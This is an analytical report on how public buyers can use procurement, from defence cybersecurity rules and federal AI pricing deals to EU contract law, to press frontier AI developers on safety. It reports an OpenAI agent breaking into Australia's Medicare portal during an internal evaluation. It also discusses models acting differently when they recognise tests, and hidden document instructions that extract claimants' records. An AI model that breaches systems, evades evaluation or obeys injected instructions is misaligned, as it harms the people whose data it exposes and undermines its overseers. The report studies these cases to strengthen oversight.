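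MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) describes a survey of defense suppliers after a pause in Phase 2 of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). It found that 78.2% of respondents were still working towards certification or already had it, while 21.9% had delayed it or slowed down significantly. About a fifth had paused spending on certification, but at least three-quarters reported no change in spending on each kind of security technology and work the survey asked about.

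These figures probably make the programme look more robust than it is. The survey came from Redspin, which sells assessments, and its respondents are likely to be people who take certification seriously. The 78.2% also includes companies that had finished before the pause and had no decision left to make. Respondents answered in summer 2026, when many must have expected the phase to return after the 60-day review.

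Only 23.3% of main contractors said they were relaxing the Phase 2 requirements for their own suppliers, and 39.5% had not decided. Among subcontractors, 10.6% had heard from their main contractor that it was pausing its requirements, and 76.6% had heard nothing. Once large private buyers have adopted a requirement, it is harder for the government to remove than it was to introduce. A small machine shop, for example, may still need a certificate because its biggest customer wants one, whatever the department does.

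The evidence so far consists mainly of what companies say about their plans and spending. It suggests that CMMC made many of them prepare, and spend money doing so, but it doesn't establish that defence data is safer or show how many break-ins were prevented. To find out whether the data is safer, the department would have to test the security of the same contractors before and after certification, and compare them with contractors not yet certified.

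The repeated delays also did harm that no survey will show. Companies that paid for certification early expected an advantage over rivals that waited, and they lost much of it in July 2026. The companies that waited spent less, and they will remember that the next time the department announces a date.

### Software forms, carbon plans and modern slavery scores

Other staged programmes have produced many completed forms but little published evidence of their effects. From 2024, US agencies collected a secure software attestation, in which a software company's chief executive or a delegate confirmed that the company followed certain development practices. In January 2026, the White House budget office reportedly withdrew the government-wide requirement and let each agency decide whether to keep the form. No one seems to have shown that the attestation led to safer software. The forms can't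 be used to test this, because nearly every company that wanted to keep selling to the government had to sign much the same statement.

The NHS in England phased in its requirements more gradually. Its 2021 supplier roadmap set a date for each one, and it has offered suppliers a voluntary online sustainability self-assessment that earns no points in a tender. Since April 2023, companies bidding for contracts worth more than £5 million a year have had to publish a carbon reduction plan, and a year later the NHS extended a lighter version of this requirement to smaller contracts. The roadmap later covers a wider range of emissions. From 2030, the NHS intends to buy only from suppliers that can demonstrate progress.

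Suppliers to the NHS knew when each requirement would take effect, and a large group of hospitals was asking for the same thing. But a supplier can meet the current requirement with a document before it has cut any emissions, so a growing number of published plans doesn't show that emissions have fallen. The emissions figures in the plans could eventually allow a proper study, but researchers would have to compare NHS suppliers with similar companies that don't sell to the NHS, because many firms are cutting emissions for other reasons, such as energy prices.

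The UK's Modern Slavery Assessment Tool, a questionnaire about forced labour, gives suppliers a score and recommendations. Suppliers can retake it, so it should be possible to track whether they improve, but the government does not appear to have published scores for the same suppliers over several years. Rising scores would also be hard to interpret, because a company might have started inspecting its factories or might have learned which answers earn a better score. A company that looked harder for forced labour could also find more of it, and so give a more worrying but more honest account.

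### How much checking is worth paying for?

*Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, drew lessons for AI from cybersecurity purchasing rules. It took a fairly positive view of the rules, but it was written before CMMC requirements reached any contracts. The US government is such a large customer that its cybersecurity framework had become close to a worldwide standard, and members of Congress and industry leaders wanted to copy the approach for AI.

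CSET also listed difficulties. Two of them, matching the requirements to the risk and deciding when to trust a supplier and when to check, describe the trouble with CMMC rather well. CSET mainly recommended sorting AI systems into risk categories and keeping costly audits for the categories that need them. It also wanted the government to train its purchasing staff and write contracts that require suppliers to report incidents.

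To make up for the government's shortage of skilled staff, CSET proposed using outside auditors and leaving the final decision to officials. Experience with CMMC, the defence programme, suggests this is harder than it sounded, because the programme used outside assessors but didn't have enough of them. A public buyer that plans to require audits should count the available auditors before it sets the date. If 100 assessors can each check 20 companies a year, an invented but plausible figure, they need ten years to check 20,000 companies once.

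Outside checks can cost less. The US Green Building Council also checked each building before certifying it, for a fee of about $2,000 on a project that cost millions. It could judge much of its checklist from designs and documents, whereas a defence assessor has to examine a working computer system that is constantly changing. The hiring rule involved far fewer checks, perhaps because employers already reported the racial make-up of their workforce on a standard form, so officials could see which workplaces to inspect.

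Sorting by risk would help defence suppliers only if the department sorted well. CMMC already had levels, but they depended on which information a contractor held, and officials often marked that information badly. According to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, witnesses at the November hearing said companies ended up protecting whole packages of documents because a small part was sensitive. One witness said the department's task force had concluded that clearer marking would do the most to reduce the number of companies facing these costs.

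Better marking won't resolve every difficult case. Allison Giddens, who co-owns a precision manufacturer in Georgia, told the subcommittee about suppliers that do specialised work such as heat treatment. They need the engineering drawing to treat the part correctly, and her company can't black out the sensitive details without removing the ones they need. If such a supplier can't afford to meet the security requirements, the department has to help it pay, find a secure way for it to view the drawing, or do without that supplier.

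## How much influence does a public buyer have over a frontier AI developer?

The Pentagon has less financial leverage over a frontier AI developer, which has many other customers, than over a machine shop that depends on defence work. Anthropic gets less than 1% of its annual revenue from contracts with government agencies, according to the share prospectus described in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Public buyers can still influence such a company, but mainly through means other than their spending.

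### The Pentagon's share of Anthropic's revenue

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon could spend much less than that ceiling. The table compares the ceiling with Anthropic's annualized revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

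| Date | Annualized revenue | Full $200m as a share | $100m a year as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9bn | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| March 2026 | $19bn | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| End of July 2026 | Over $65bn | 0.3% | 0.15% |

The first two revenue figures come from Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026), which relied on people familiar with the matter. The last comes from a single-source Reuters report from August 2026, but it is plausible. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, and four such quarters would total about $67 billion. It also puts growth at 45% in three months, a pace at which Anthropic could make up a 1% loss of revenue in about three days.

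The Pentagon is only one of Anthropic's public customers. In March 2026, the company's head of public sector told a court that it had expected more than $500 million in recurring public-sector revenue that year, over $150 million of it tied to the Defense Department (The Standard, *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, 2026). That $500 million was about 2.6% of Anthropic's annualized revenue then, well above the share in the prospectus. Both shares could be right, because the larger one is based on a forecast, seems to include sales through defence contractors, and dates from before most of the year's growth.

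The public sector's importance as a customer is harder to measure at other developers. An OpenAI spokesperson has said that the company has over 1 million users in federal, state and local government, but user numbers are a poor guide to revenue when a whole agency could pay $1 a year. Mint reports that SpaceX, whose AI business makes the Grok models, told investors that good relations with US agencies are critical to the company. A government that buys rocket launches from SpaceX may therefore have more influence over Grok than its spending on Grok suggests.

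### Cheap requests and expensive ones

Influence also depends on how much the developer would have to give up. The investment rule from the tender example gives a rough idea of what a developer would accept. Suppose Anthropic would keep half of a $200 million contract as profit, thinks the Pentagon is 90% likely to score a safety requirement, and expects compliance to raise its chance of winning by 20 percentage points. The expected gain is 0.9 × 0.2 × $100 million, or $18 million. All of these inputs except the size of the contract are invented.

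For $18 million, a developer could write a much fuller system card, answer a long questionnaire and pay for several outside tests, but it would not delay a new model. At $65 billion a year, Anthropic takes in about $5.4 billion a month. If a delay reduced one month's revenue by 1%, Anthropic would lose $54 million in sales, or $27 million in profit at the same margin. A public buyer therefore has a decent chance of getting information, tests and contract terms, but is unlikely to change a release date with money alone.

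The calculation changes if the developer expects government business to grow. Anthropic's head of public sector told the court that the company had projected multiple billions of dollars of such business over the next five years. A developer might accept a requirement that costs more than the current contract is worth to stay eligible for later contracts. But it has to believe that public buyers will keep applying the requirement, and the history of cybersecurity certification for defence contractors is a reason to doubt that they will.

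### Clearances and reputation

A government contract can also bring security approvals that private customers can't grant. Before Anthropic could support classified projects, a Pentagon agency vetted it for 18 months and granted it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 Claude also received the highest levels of federal cloud authorisation for unclassified and controlled unclassified information. A company with these approvals can compete for work that is closed to rivals without them.

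A government's opinion of a company may also affect the company's private customers. The best evidence comes from early 2026, when the Trump administration blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over limits on military use. Anthropic's finance chief told the court that the measures could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, many times the value of the Pentagon agreement. Another executive said that a financial technology customer had cited the dispute when it cut a $10 million contract to $5 million, and that more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns. A partner also switched from Claude to a rival model for work at the Food and Drug Administration, which cost Anthropic more than $100 million in expected revenue.

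Anthropic gave these figures to persuade a judge that it was being harmed, so it had a strong incentive to choose alarming ones. Its total revenue then more than tripled in about five months. The executives may still have been right, because the judge blocked the measures in late March and nobody knows what would have happened if they had stayed in place.

Most public buyers have far less power than this. If an English city declines to renew a Claude subscription, banks in New York won't reconsider theirs. The court ruled in August that even the Pentagon could not lawfully do what it did, although it remained free to choose another vendor. The evidence also concerns official condemnation, so it is unclear whether official approval brings in many private customers, or whether a developer would change its safety practices to get it.

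### Few substitutes

A buyer has more influence if it can credibly threaten to switch vendors. According to Anthropic's *Complaint* (2026), Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems in March 2026. Anthropic had an interest in presenting itself as hard to replace, but the Pentagon did give its offices 180 days to remove the company's products. Replacing a model takes time partly because the Pentagon and cloud providers run security tests and evaluations on each new Claude model before approving it for operational use.

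Civilian agencies have more choice. They can buy ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Grok, and the partner working for the Food and Drug Administration did switch. Agencies can also host an open-weight model themselves. In ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*, the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog, recommends open-weight models as a cheaper alternative. He notes that foreign developers make many of them, which restricts federal use, though US companies have started to release more.

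A buyer with four possible suppliers may be able to negotiate a good price but not a safety commitment. If none of the four will let outsiders inspect how it protects its models from theft, switching between them won't get the buyer an inspection. The buyer then has to drop the requirement, do without frontier AI for that purpose, or persuade at least one developer that the contract is worth allowing an inspection.

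### From $1 to a usage bill

In 2025 US agencies got frontier AI for almost nothing. GSA negotiated the offers under OneGov, its programme for buying technology for the whole federal government. ChatGPT Enterprise had cost $191 per user a year, so an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000, according to a GSA spokesperson cited in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. Under the new offer, that agency would pay $1 for all of them. Grok followed at 42 cents per agency, in an offer that GSA (2025) called its longest to date.

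The three offers from August 2025 have since changed:

| Developer | First offer | Later terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency for a year | 50% off usage charges, from October 2026 to the end of 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 | 40% off usage charges, agreed in October 2026 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency for a year | Same price, extended twice and now due to end on 28 February 2027 |

OpenAI says it also dropped its standard monthly fee of $15 per user. OpenAI and Anthropic customers now pay for tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes, with no minimum order. FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* reported the Google extension. A GSA official had already warned that prices would "eventually increase", according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*.

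Critics of the first offers included Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force, who called the deals "100% designed to get people locked in" and filed protests with GAO. GAO dismissed the protests for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on his claim. Garland (2026), in *The coming AI reckoning*, points out that the cheap offers generally covered the developers' own chat windows but not the programming interfaces that agencies need to build tools that work with several models. An agency could therefore get used to a $1 product without having a cheap way to build tools that would make it easy to replace.

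Something similar happened after foreign cyberattacks in the early 2020s, when Microsoft offered federal customers a free security upgrade. ProPublica's *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* reports that once agencies had installed it, switching suppliers would have been so cumbersome and costly that they had little choice but to pay for the subscription. Microsoft says its only goal was to answer an urgent request from the administration. Garland also cites the $930 million a year that the Department of Veterans Affairs pays for Microsoft software as an example of what a $1 deal might turn into after 30 years.

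That comparison is speculative. Staff can probably switch chat tools in a week, but they can't move that quickly from an office suite with decades of files. A model built into an agency's claims system is harder to replace than a chat tool, because the agency has to rewrite instructions, repeat its tests and retrain its caseworkers. The scale of use is also uncertain. GSA counted about 3.4 million people with access by May 2026, slightly more than the estimated federal workforce, but some of them may not use the tools.

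The new pricing should make it easier for agencies to switch developers, since an agency with no minimum order can move its work at any time. GAO's chief scientist expects federal AI use to slow over eight to ten months as the promotional prices end. If agencies cut back when the price rises, they are less dependent than the critics feared. During the $1 period, though, an agency unhappy with a developer's safety practices could withhold only $1 in payment.

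### How 53 cents can decide a tender

Near-free offers also distort scoring. If price is worth 40 points and the buyer scores each price in proportion to the lowest bid, a lowest bid of $0.47 gets all 40 points and a bid of $1.00 gets 40 × 0.47/1.00, or 18.8. The 53-cent difference in price creates a 21.2-point gap. If safety is worth 20 points and the bids tie on quality, the $1.00 bidder loses even if it gets full marks for safety and its rival gets none.

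Smaller price differences also affect the scores. If a third bidder offers $0.42, the $0.47 bid loses 4.3 points and drops to 35.7. If somebody bids zero, every other bidder gets no points for price. This tender is hypothetical, since GSA announced the OneGov offers as separate agreements, but any buyer that invites free trials could have the same problem.

The simplest remedy is to score each bid on what the buyer expects to pay over the whole contract. Suppose one bidder charges $0.47 for the first year and the other charges $1.00, and the next two years of usage cost $200,000 and $220,000 respectively. The cheaper bid still gets 40 points, but the other now gets 36.4, and a modest lead on safety can outweigh that 3.6-point gap. The buyer could also score prices against its budget instead of the lowest bid. With a budget of $200,000, the 53-cent difference in first-year prices would be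 worth about a ten-thousandth of a point.

But usage costs are hard to predict. The analyst firm Gartner complains that vendors don't clearly explain how they calculate token charges, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. A few heavy users can also account for much of the bill. A buyer that already plans to test the bidders' products can record what each charges to answer the same 200 benefits questions. This is better than comparing prices per token, because one model may write much longer answers than another.

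Paying by the token doesn't reward a developer for better answers. A former Defense Department official argues in FedScoop's *The government is buying AI by the token. It should buy results* that such contracts bring in more money when an agent loops through extra steps, whether or not the user benefits. A buyer could instead tie part of the payment to accuracy. Tying it to a developer's precautions against rare disasters would be harder, because most months would pass without a disaster even if the developer took no precautions.

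### Who can change the model

Even a large customer may have no direct influence over the developer. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic supplies the models but can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it can't alter a model or shut it down once it is running. However, only Anthropic can change how it trains the next version.

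Bigger customers also get better terms. The Pentagon's platform partners agreed to a usage policy that had fewer restrictions than the commercial one and allowed, for example, analysis of foreign intelligence. An English city has to accept the standard policy. American cities can at least use GSA's agreement with OpenAI, which has terms they could hardly have negotiated alone.

Still, a small buyer's complaint can sometimes lead to a change that benefits many people, because a developer often sells the same model to all its customers. Suppose the city finds that hidden instructions in an uploaded document can make its assistant reveal claimants' records. Anthropic can't patch a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a replacement. If it fixes the weakness in its next general model, hospitals and banks using that model get the fix too. Customers also share the benefit of work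 the developer does once for each model, such as testing whether it helps people make weapons.

This is less certain than it sounds, because developers can make separate versions. Commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes block it. Claude Gov has a limited monitor that can't intervene and records risk scores Anthropic can't see. In 2025, the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission. There is no indication that other customers got the same change, or should have.

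A developer will probably extend a change to all its customers if it is cheap and the others like it, and otherwise limit it to the buyer who asked. A buyer who wants the change to reach other customers should therefore ask which versions the developer will change, and put the answer in the contract.

### Buying together

Public bodies can also combine their purchases. GSA wants OneGov to be the "one buyer" for US federal agencies, which for decades negotiated separately and often paid different prices for the same product. The programme produced nearly two dozen deals in about nine months, according to FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*. The chief information officer of the agency that runs Medicare said using it was a "no-brainer", because otherwise 50 agencies might negotiate for similar services.

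The clearest result of government buying power so far is lower prices. Low prices are weak evidence of influence over safety, since developers had their own reasons to give away a product they hoped millions of officials would come to rely on. GSA's AI terms in the OpenAI agreement mostly protect government data. Even if all the agencies that buy from Anthropic acted together, they would still be a small customer.

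Joint buying could still help by reducing the work of answering safety requests. If 200 cities each send a developer 30 questions of their own, it has 6,000 questions to answer and may reasonably ignore the smaller cities. If they agree on one set of 30, the developer can answer once, and it risks losing 200 customers if it refuses. The threat works only if the cities are willing to stop buying. Some will already depend on the product, and the developer can offer them a separate discount. Buyers may also negotiate separately, as some federal agencies have done by using the OneGov deals as a starting point for their own contracts outside GSA.

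A central buyer's mistake can also affect every agency that buys through it. In February 2026, GSA suspended all Anthropic models on its shared AI platform because of the Pentagon dispute, then restored them after the court's injunction, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Gives US Agencies 50% Off Models, Ending $1 Per Year Deal* (2026). Agencies that had no complaint about Claude lost access to it on that platform. Separate buyers who share questions and test results would keep more of their freedom but have less bargaining power.

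### The Medicare portal

None of these methods gives a buyer much control over what a developer does outside the contract. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents the government released to parliament. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and ministers described the impact as minor.

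The agent was taking part in an internal OpenAI evaluation, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, and was not a product the Australian government was using. Even a perfect contract for a benefits assistant would have made no difference, and the incident duty in the GSA clause probably wouldn't have applied either.

OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

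A government that buys from OpenAI could write a broader reporting duty into its contract, requiring the company to tell a named security contact within 72 hours of learning that any of its models, whether for sale or not, had entered the government's systems without permission. Under that duty, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, almost four weeks earlier than it did. The duty would not have shortened the nearly eight weeks before OpenAI documented the breach, and it would not help a public body whose government has no contract with the developer.

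Australia set up a taskforce to review how it handles AI-related cyber incidents and began a forensic investigation. The minister responsible for Services Australia asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected government site, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The government also plans AI safety legislation for 2027, but it does not appear to have changed its purchasing rules in response to the incident. It could easily add a question to its published list for AI suppliers, asking how the developer confines and monitors agents during its own tests.

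## Can a buyer judge the developer as well as its product?

A government that asks how OpenAI confines its agents during internal tests is asking about the company, not the product it is buying. European procurement law gives buyers a lot of freedom to judge a product and how the seller made it, but much less to judge the seller's general conduct. A European public buyer can therefore probably score how a developer tested and secured the model it will supply, but probably not whether the developer is a responsible company. US agencies have more room to judge the company. Buyers anywhere will find it harder to verify a developer's answers than to find a lawful way to ask the questions.

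### The coffee machines of North Holland

The main EU rule, Article 67 of Directive 2014/24/EU, requires award criteria to be linked to the subject matter of the contract. A criterion meets this test if it concerns any stage in the life cycle of the goods or services being bought, including how they were produced or traded, even if the finished product looks no different. A buyer may, for example, favour goods made without toxic chemicals. But the directive's preamble excludes criteria about "general corporate policy", so a buyer can't require bidders to have a particular policy on social or environmental responsibility. The same limit applies to contract terms.

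The best-known case on this distinction is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Commission v Kingdom of the Netherlands* (2012), decided under an older directive with similar rules. In August 2008 the Dutch province of North Holland invited bids to supply and run its coffee machines, and announced that it wanted more organic and fair trade products in them. It relied on two private labels. EKO marks products with at least 95% organic ingredients. Max Havelaar marks goods bought from small producers in developing countries on better terms than the market would give them. The European Commission took the Netherlands to court over the tender.

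The province had offered points for ingredients such as milk and sugar that carried the labels. The Commission argued that the labels, especially Max Havelaar, concerned the bidders' general policy and not the products. The court disagreed, because the criterion covered only the ingredients for these machines and not what a bidder bought for its other customers. The court had already let a buyer favour electricity from renewable sources, although it is the same to the user as other electricity, just as fair trade sugar may taste the same as other sugar. It also accepted that a social criterion may benefit people other than the product's users.

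The points were unlawful anyway, because the province had rewarded the labels themselves. It should have listed the standards behind them and let bidders prove in any suitable way that they met those standards. The demand for EKO coffee was unlawful for much the same reason. The court never decided whether the province could demand Max Havelaar coffee, because the Commission had challenged that demand under the wrong rule.

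Bidders also had to explain how they met "criteria of sustainability of purchases and socially responsible business". The Dutch government called this a condition for carrying out the contract, but the court treated it as a test of the company, because the province had worded it generally and listed it among the minimum requirements for bidders, alongside turnover and insurance. The law's closed list of permitted tests did not include it. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment in Case C-368/10 Commission v Netherlands* (2012), the wording was also too vague for bidders to interpret it in the same way.

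A city that wants safer AI could make each of the province's choices:

| In the coffee tender | In an AI tender | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Points for fair trade ingredients in these machines | Points for evidence that the developer tested this model for dangerous capabilities | Probably lawful, if the city can verify the evidence |
| Points for a named label | Points for a named certificate or a test by a named institute | Risky unless the city accepts equivalent proof |
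| A duty to be a "socially responsible business" | A duty to have "a responsible approach to AI" | Probably unlawful |

The 2014 directive made labels easier to use. A buyer may now name a label without spelling out the standards behind it, but all the label's requirements must be linked to what the buyer is purchasing (Giosa, 2026). This rule is a problem for a certificate such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how a whole organisation manages AI. Giosa worries that a strict reading of the rule discourages buyers from using general certificates.

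### Is a safety framework part of making the model?

No court appears to have decided whether a developer's safety framework concerns the product or the company, and there is a decent argument for each.

A developer applies its framework while it makes the model. It trains a version, tests whether that version could help someone build a biological weapon, compares the result with a threshold, adds safeguards if necessary and decides whether to release it. Without these steps, the customer might get a different product, or none. The steps are at least as closely connected to production as the price a trader paid a sugar farmer. The coffee judgment suggests it doesn't matter that the precautions mostly protect people other than the city's benefit claimants.

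On the other hand, a framework applies to every model the company makes, including models it has not started and models it will never sell. The developer can rewrite it the day after the award without changing anything about the city's assistant. This looks a lot like the corporate responsibility policy that buyers may not demand. In the renewable electricity case, the Austrian buyer had given points for renewable electricity that a bidder could supply beyond the amount the buyer expected to use. The court rejected this criterion because the extra electricity was not part of the contract. A criterion about how a developer will treat next year's model also concerns something outside the contract.

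It is probably most sensible to split the framework, treating what the developer did to the model in the contract as part of production and its promises about other models as company policy. To tell them apart, a buyer can ask whether the developer could take a given step for one model and skip it for another. It could test one model for help with weapons and not the next, just as a trader can sell both fair trade and ordinary sugar. A promise never to train a model above a certain level of danger isn't tied in this way to a particular product, such as a benefits assistant.

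Security of the model's weights is a harder case. The weights are a specific set of files, but the developer usually protects them with the same networks, guards and staff checks as everything else it owns. The city can better justify requiring this security by explaining why the files matter to the service. A thief with a copy could take as long as they liked to find hidden instructions that make the assistant reveal claimants' records, then use them on the city's assistant.

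It should not matter that the bidder is a reseller, because the link depends on the product and not on who carried out each step. The sugar farmers in North Holland weren't bidders either. The reseller still has to obtain the evidence, and the city has to be able to use it. Under Article 67, a buyer must publish specifications that allow it to verify what bidders claim, and must check the claims if it has doubts. A losing bidder could therefore challenge a criterion even if its link was valid, if the city had no way to check the answers.

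### The British and American rules

The English city's tender comes under the *Procurement Act 2023*, which defines the subject matter of a contract much as EU law does, including any aspect of the production, trading or other life-cycle stage of the goods or services. The Act does not repeat the EU sentence about general corporate policy, so the city may have slightly more freedom, but its criteria must still relate to the subject matter. British courts don't have to follow the coffee judgment when they interpret the Act, although lawyers will probably cite it. The city would be wise to ask about "the model supplied under this contract" and leave out the developer's values.

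Selection conditions help the city less, because the law allows them to cover only a supplier's capacity to perform the contract. The city could require evidence that the reseller can get serious weaknesses in the model fixed, since the assistant can't run safely without that. It would struggle to defend a condition about biological weapons testing, because a reseller can supply an assistant that answers housing questions even if the developer never ran those tests. The Act also allows a buyer to exclude a supplier that threatens national security, but a system card with little detail is hardly enough for that.

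In the US, which has no subject-matter rule like the European one, agencies may restrict competition only as far as their needs or another law require, so an agency has to connect a safety requirement with its own work. Before awarding a contract, the contracting officer must also find that the company is "responsible". Under the long-standing standards in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the officer looks at the company's finances, past performance, integrity and business ethics, technical skills and ability to deliver on time. A developer that had lied to federal customers about its tests could fail on integrity, but an honest developer with a weak safety framework probably wouldn't.

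The officer has long been able to add special standards for a particular purchase if the tender states them and they apply to every bidder. An agency that wants a model for sensitive cybersecurity work could require an outside audit of how the developer protects the model's weights. A responsibility finding is pass or fail, so a developer gets no credit for exceeding the standard. To reward better practice, the agency must make it a scored factor and say so in the tender.

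If a reseller bids, the officer normally judges the reseller and leaves the reseller to judge its subcontractors. The regulation has also let officers judge a subcontractor directly when this is in the government's interest, such as when subcontractors will do a substantial part of the work. If a benefits assistant is built on another company's model, that company supplies most of what the agency is paying for, so an officer would have good reason to examine it. Agencies can't use these findings as an unofficial blacklist. If they repeatedly reject a company for the same reason, the company can complain that they have barred it without following the formal procedure.

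### The proposed EU reform

On 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the three main procurement directives with a single regulation, the Public Procurement Act. The Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act* still lists the link to the subject matter of the contract as an overarching principle. According to the press release reproduced in Europalov's *Forordning om offentlige anskaffelser* (2026), quality would have to count for at least 30% of the marks, or 50% in labour-intensive contracts, unless the buyer explained how it would otherwise secure quality. Buyers would choose the quality criteria themselves, so a city could reach 30% without asking anything about safety.

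A leaked draft of the proposed EU regulation would extend the link to cover both direct and indirect connections, according to *Proposed EU Public Procurement Regulation*, a commentary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The firm thinks this would settle any remaining doubt about criteria for supply chains, which would help a buyer that wants to score the developer behind a reseller. The published text may differ from the leak.

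The same draft would let buyers exclude a company that is not reliable enough to deal with risks to security or public safety. This would test the company itself, but McCann FitzGerald expects buyers to find the test hard to apply consistently because it relies on broad risk assessments rather than proven misconduct. The Commission's examples of security risks include espionage and overreliance on foreign suppliers. European buyers may use the new power to judge where a developer is based, with little attention to how it tests its models.

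The Commission also wants to specify that the working conditions of people who carry out a contract are part of the contract's subject matter. A similar sentence about the safety testing of AI models would resolve most of the dispute about frameworks, but the Commission's explanation doesn't mention one. The proposal also wouldn't require buyers to ask about a supplier's wider conduct. *Does the proposed EU Public Procurement Act live up to expectations*, from the campaign group Swedwatch, criticises the proposal for not making social conditions mandatory. The European Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate the text, which can take up to two years.

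### Eight questions for a frontier developer

A buyer can ask all the questions below during market engagement, when it isn't scoring anything. They cover what the Australian and American question lists leave out.

| Question | Document that would answer it | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Which dangerous capabilities did you test this model for, and what result would have triggered stronger safeguards? | Safety framework and system card | A government institute or outside evaluator that can repeat the tests |
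| Which of those tests did you finish before your own staff and agents used the model? | Dated test log | An auditor with access to internal records |
| How do you protect this model's weights from theft? | Summary of an independent security audit | The auditor, or a government security agency |
| Which serious incidents have involved your models in the past two years, including in internal tests, and when did you tell the people affected? | Incident log with dates | The organisations affected, and the buyer from public reports |
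| Who outside the company tested this model, with what access, and could they publish without your approval? | The evaluator's report and terms of access | The evaluator, if the buyer contacts it |
| Who can halt a release, and when did that person last delay or stop one? | Governance policy and a record of the decision | An auditor who can interview staff |
| What have you changed in your safety framework since you released this model? | Dated versions of the framework | The buyer, by comparing them |
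| How does the version you will supply differ from the version you tested? | Version number and a list of changes to the model and its safeguards | The cloud host for the version, an evaluator for the effects |

In a European or British tender, the questions about incidents, halting a release and changes to the framework are the riskiest to score, because they mainly concern the company. The city can narrow some of them to the model it is buying, for example by asking who approved its release and whether anyone with the authority to stop the release objected.

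The question about internal use matters because a model can do damage before any customer sees it. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was in an internal evaluation, so a safety test just before public release would have come too late.

If a buyer scores incident history by taking off a point for each incident, it rewards developers that don't look for incidents or don't admit to them. It would be better to score how quickly the developer told the people affected.

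Developers have good reasons not to publish some of this. A detailed description of the defences around a model's weights would help a thief, so a buyer should normally settle for an auditor's summary. A summary is worth reading if it gives the auditor, the date, the standard and any serious weaknesses the developer had not yet fixed.

A buyer also shouldn't send all eight questions for every purchase. For a benefits assistant, the most useful ones are probably about the version supplied, outside tests and incidents. An agency that plans to let a model control other computer systems has reason to ask the rest.

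### What the documents leave out

The developer chose the tests in its system card, ran most of them and decided which results to publish. A supplier's accuracy figures have the same weakness. The city can check those figures itself, but it can't sensibly test whether a model helps people make nerve gas.

Even an honest report of "no dangerous capability found" may mean the testers didn't try very hard. A model often does better with more computing time, better instructions, or scaffolding (software that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps). A test of the bare model may therefore understate what an agent built on it can do. A buyer should ask whether the evaluators gave the model the same tools the buyer's staff will use.

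Developers can also change their frameworks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that in the past two years all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their safety promises, with no outside standard to stop them. The organisation campaigns for federal AI rules, so it has a reason to emphasise broken promises. But a buyer can easily test the claim by comparing two dated versions of a framework. A change doesn't always weaken a framework, since a developer might replace a vague promise with a narrower one it can keep.

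Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said it thought it was being tested. In an invented example, a model takes forbidden actions in 4% of real tasks but in only 0.5% of the tasks it recognises as tests, and it recognises 80% of tests. Evaluators would then see forbidden actions in 1.2% of their tests (0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 4%), less than a third of the true rate. Nobody knows exactly how often real models recognise tests.

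The buyer can make its own tests harder to recognise by using real past queries with personal details removed, and it can keep checking a sample of answers once the service is running. Tests also miss rare failures. If a model passes 200 tests out of 200, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, by the usual statistical rule of thumb, which would mean 300 failures a year in a service with 20,000 annual conversations.

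Most public buyers can't do much of this alone. *Challenges in AI Public Procurement*, which compares Germany, Italy and Spain, finds that public bodies, especially local ones, often lack the technical knowledge to evaluate AI vendors' claims. CSET, the Georgetown research centre that studied cybersecurity purchasing, suggested a national centre of excellence on AI standards to support such assessments. A central team could read each developer's documents once and share its notes with hundreds of buyers, which is far more efficient than every city hiring someone who understands system cards.

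### Tests by government institutes

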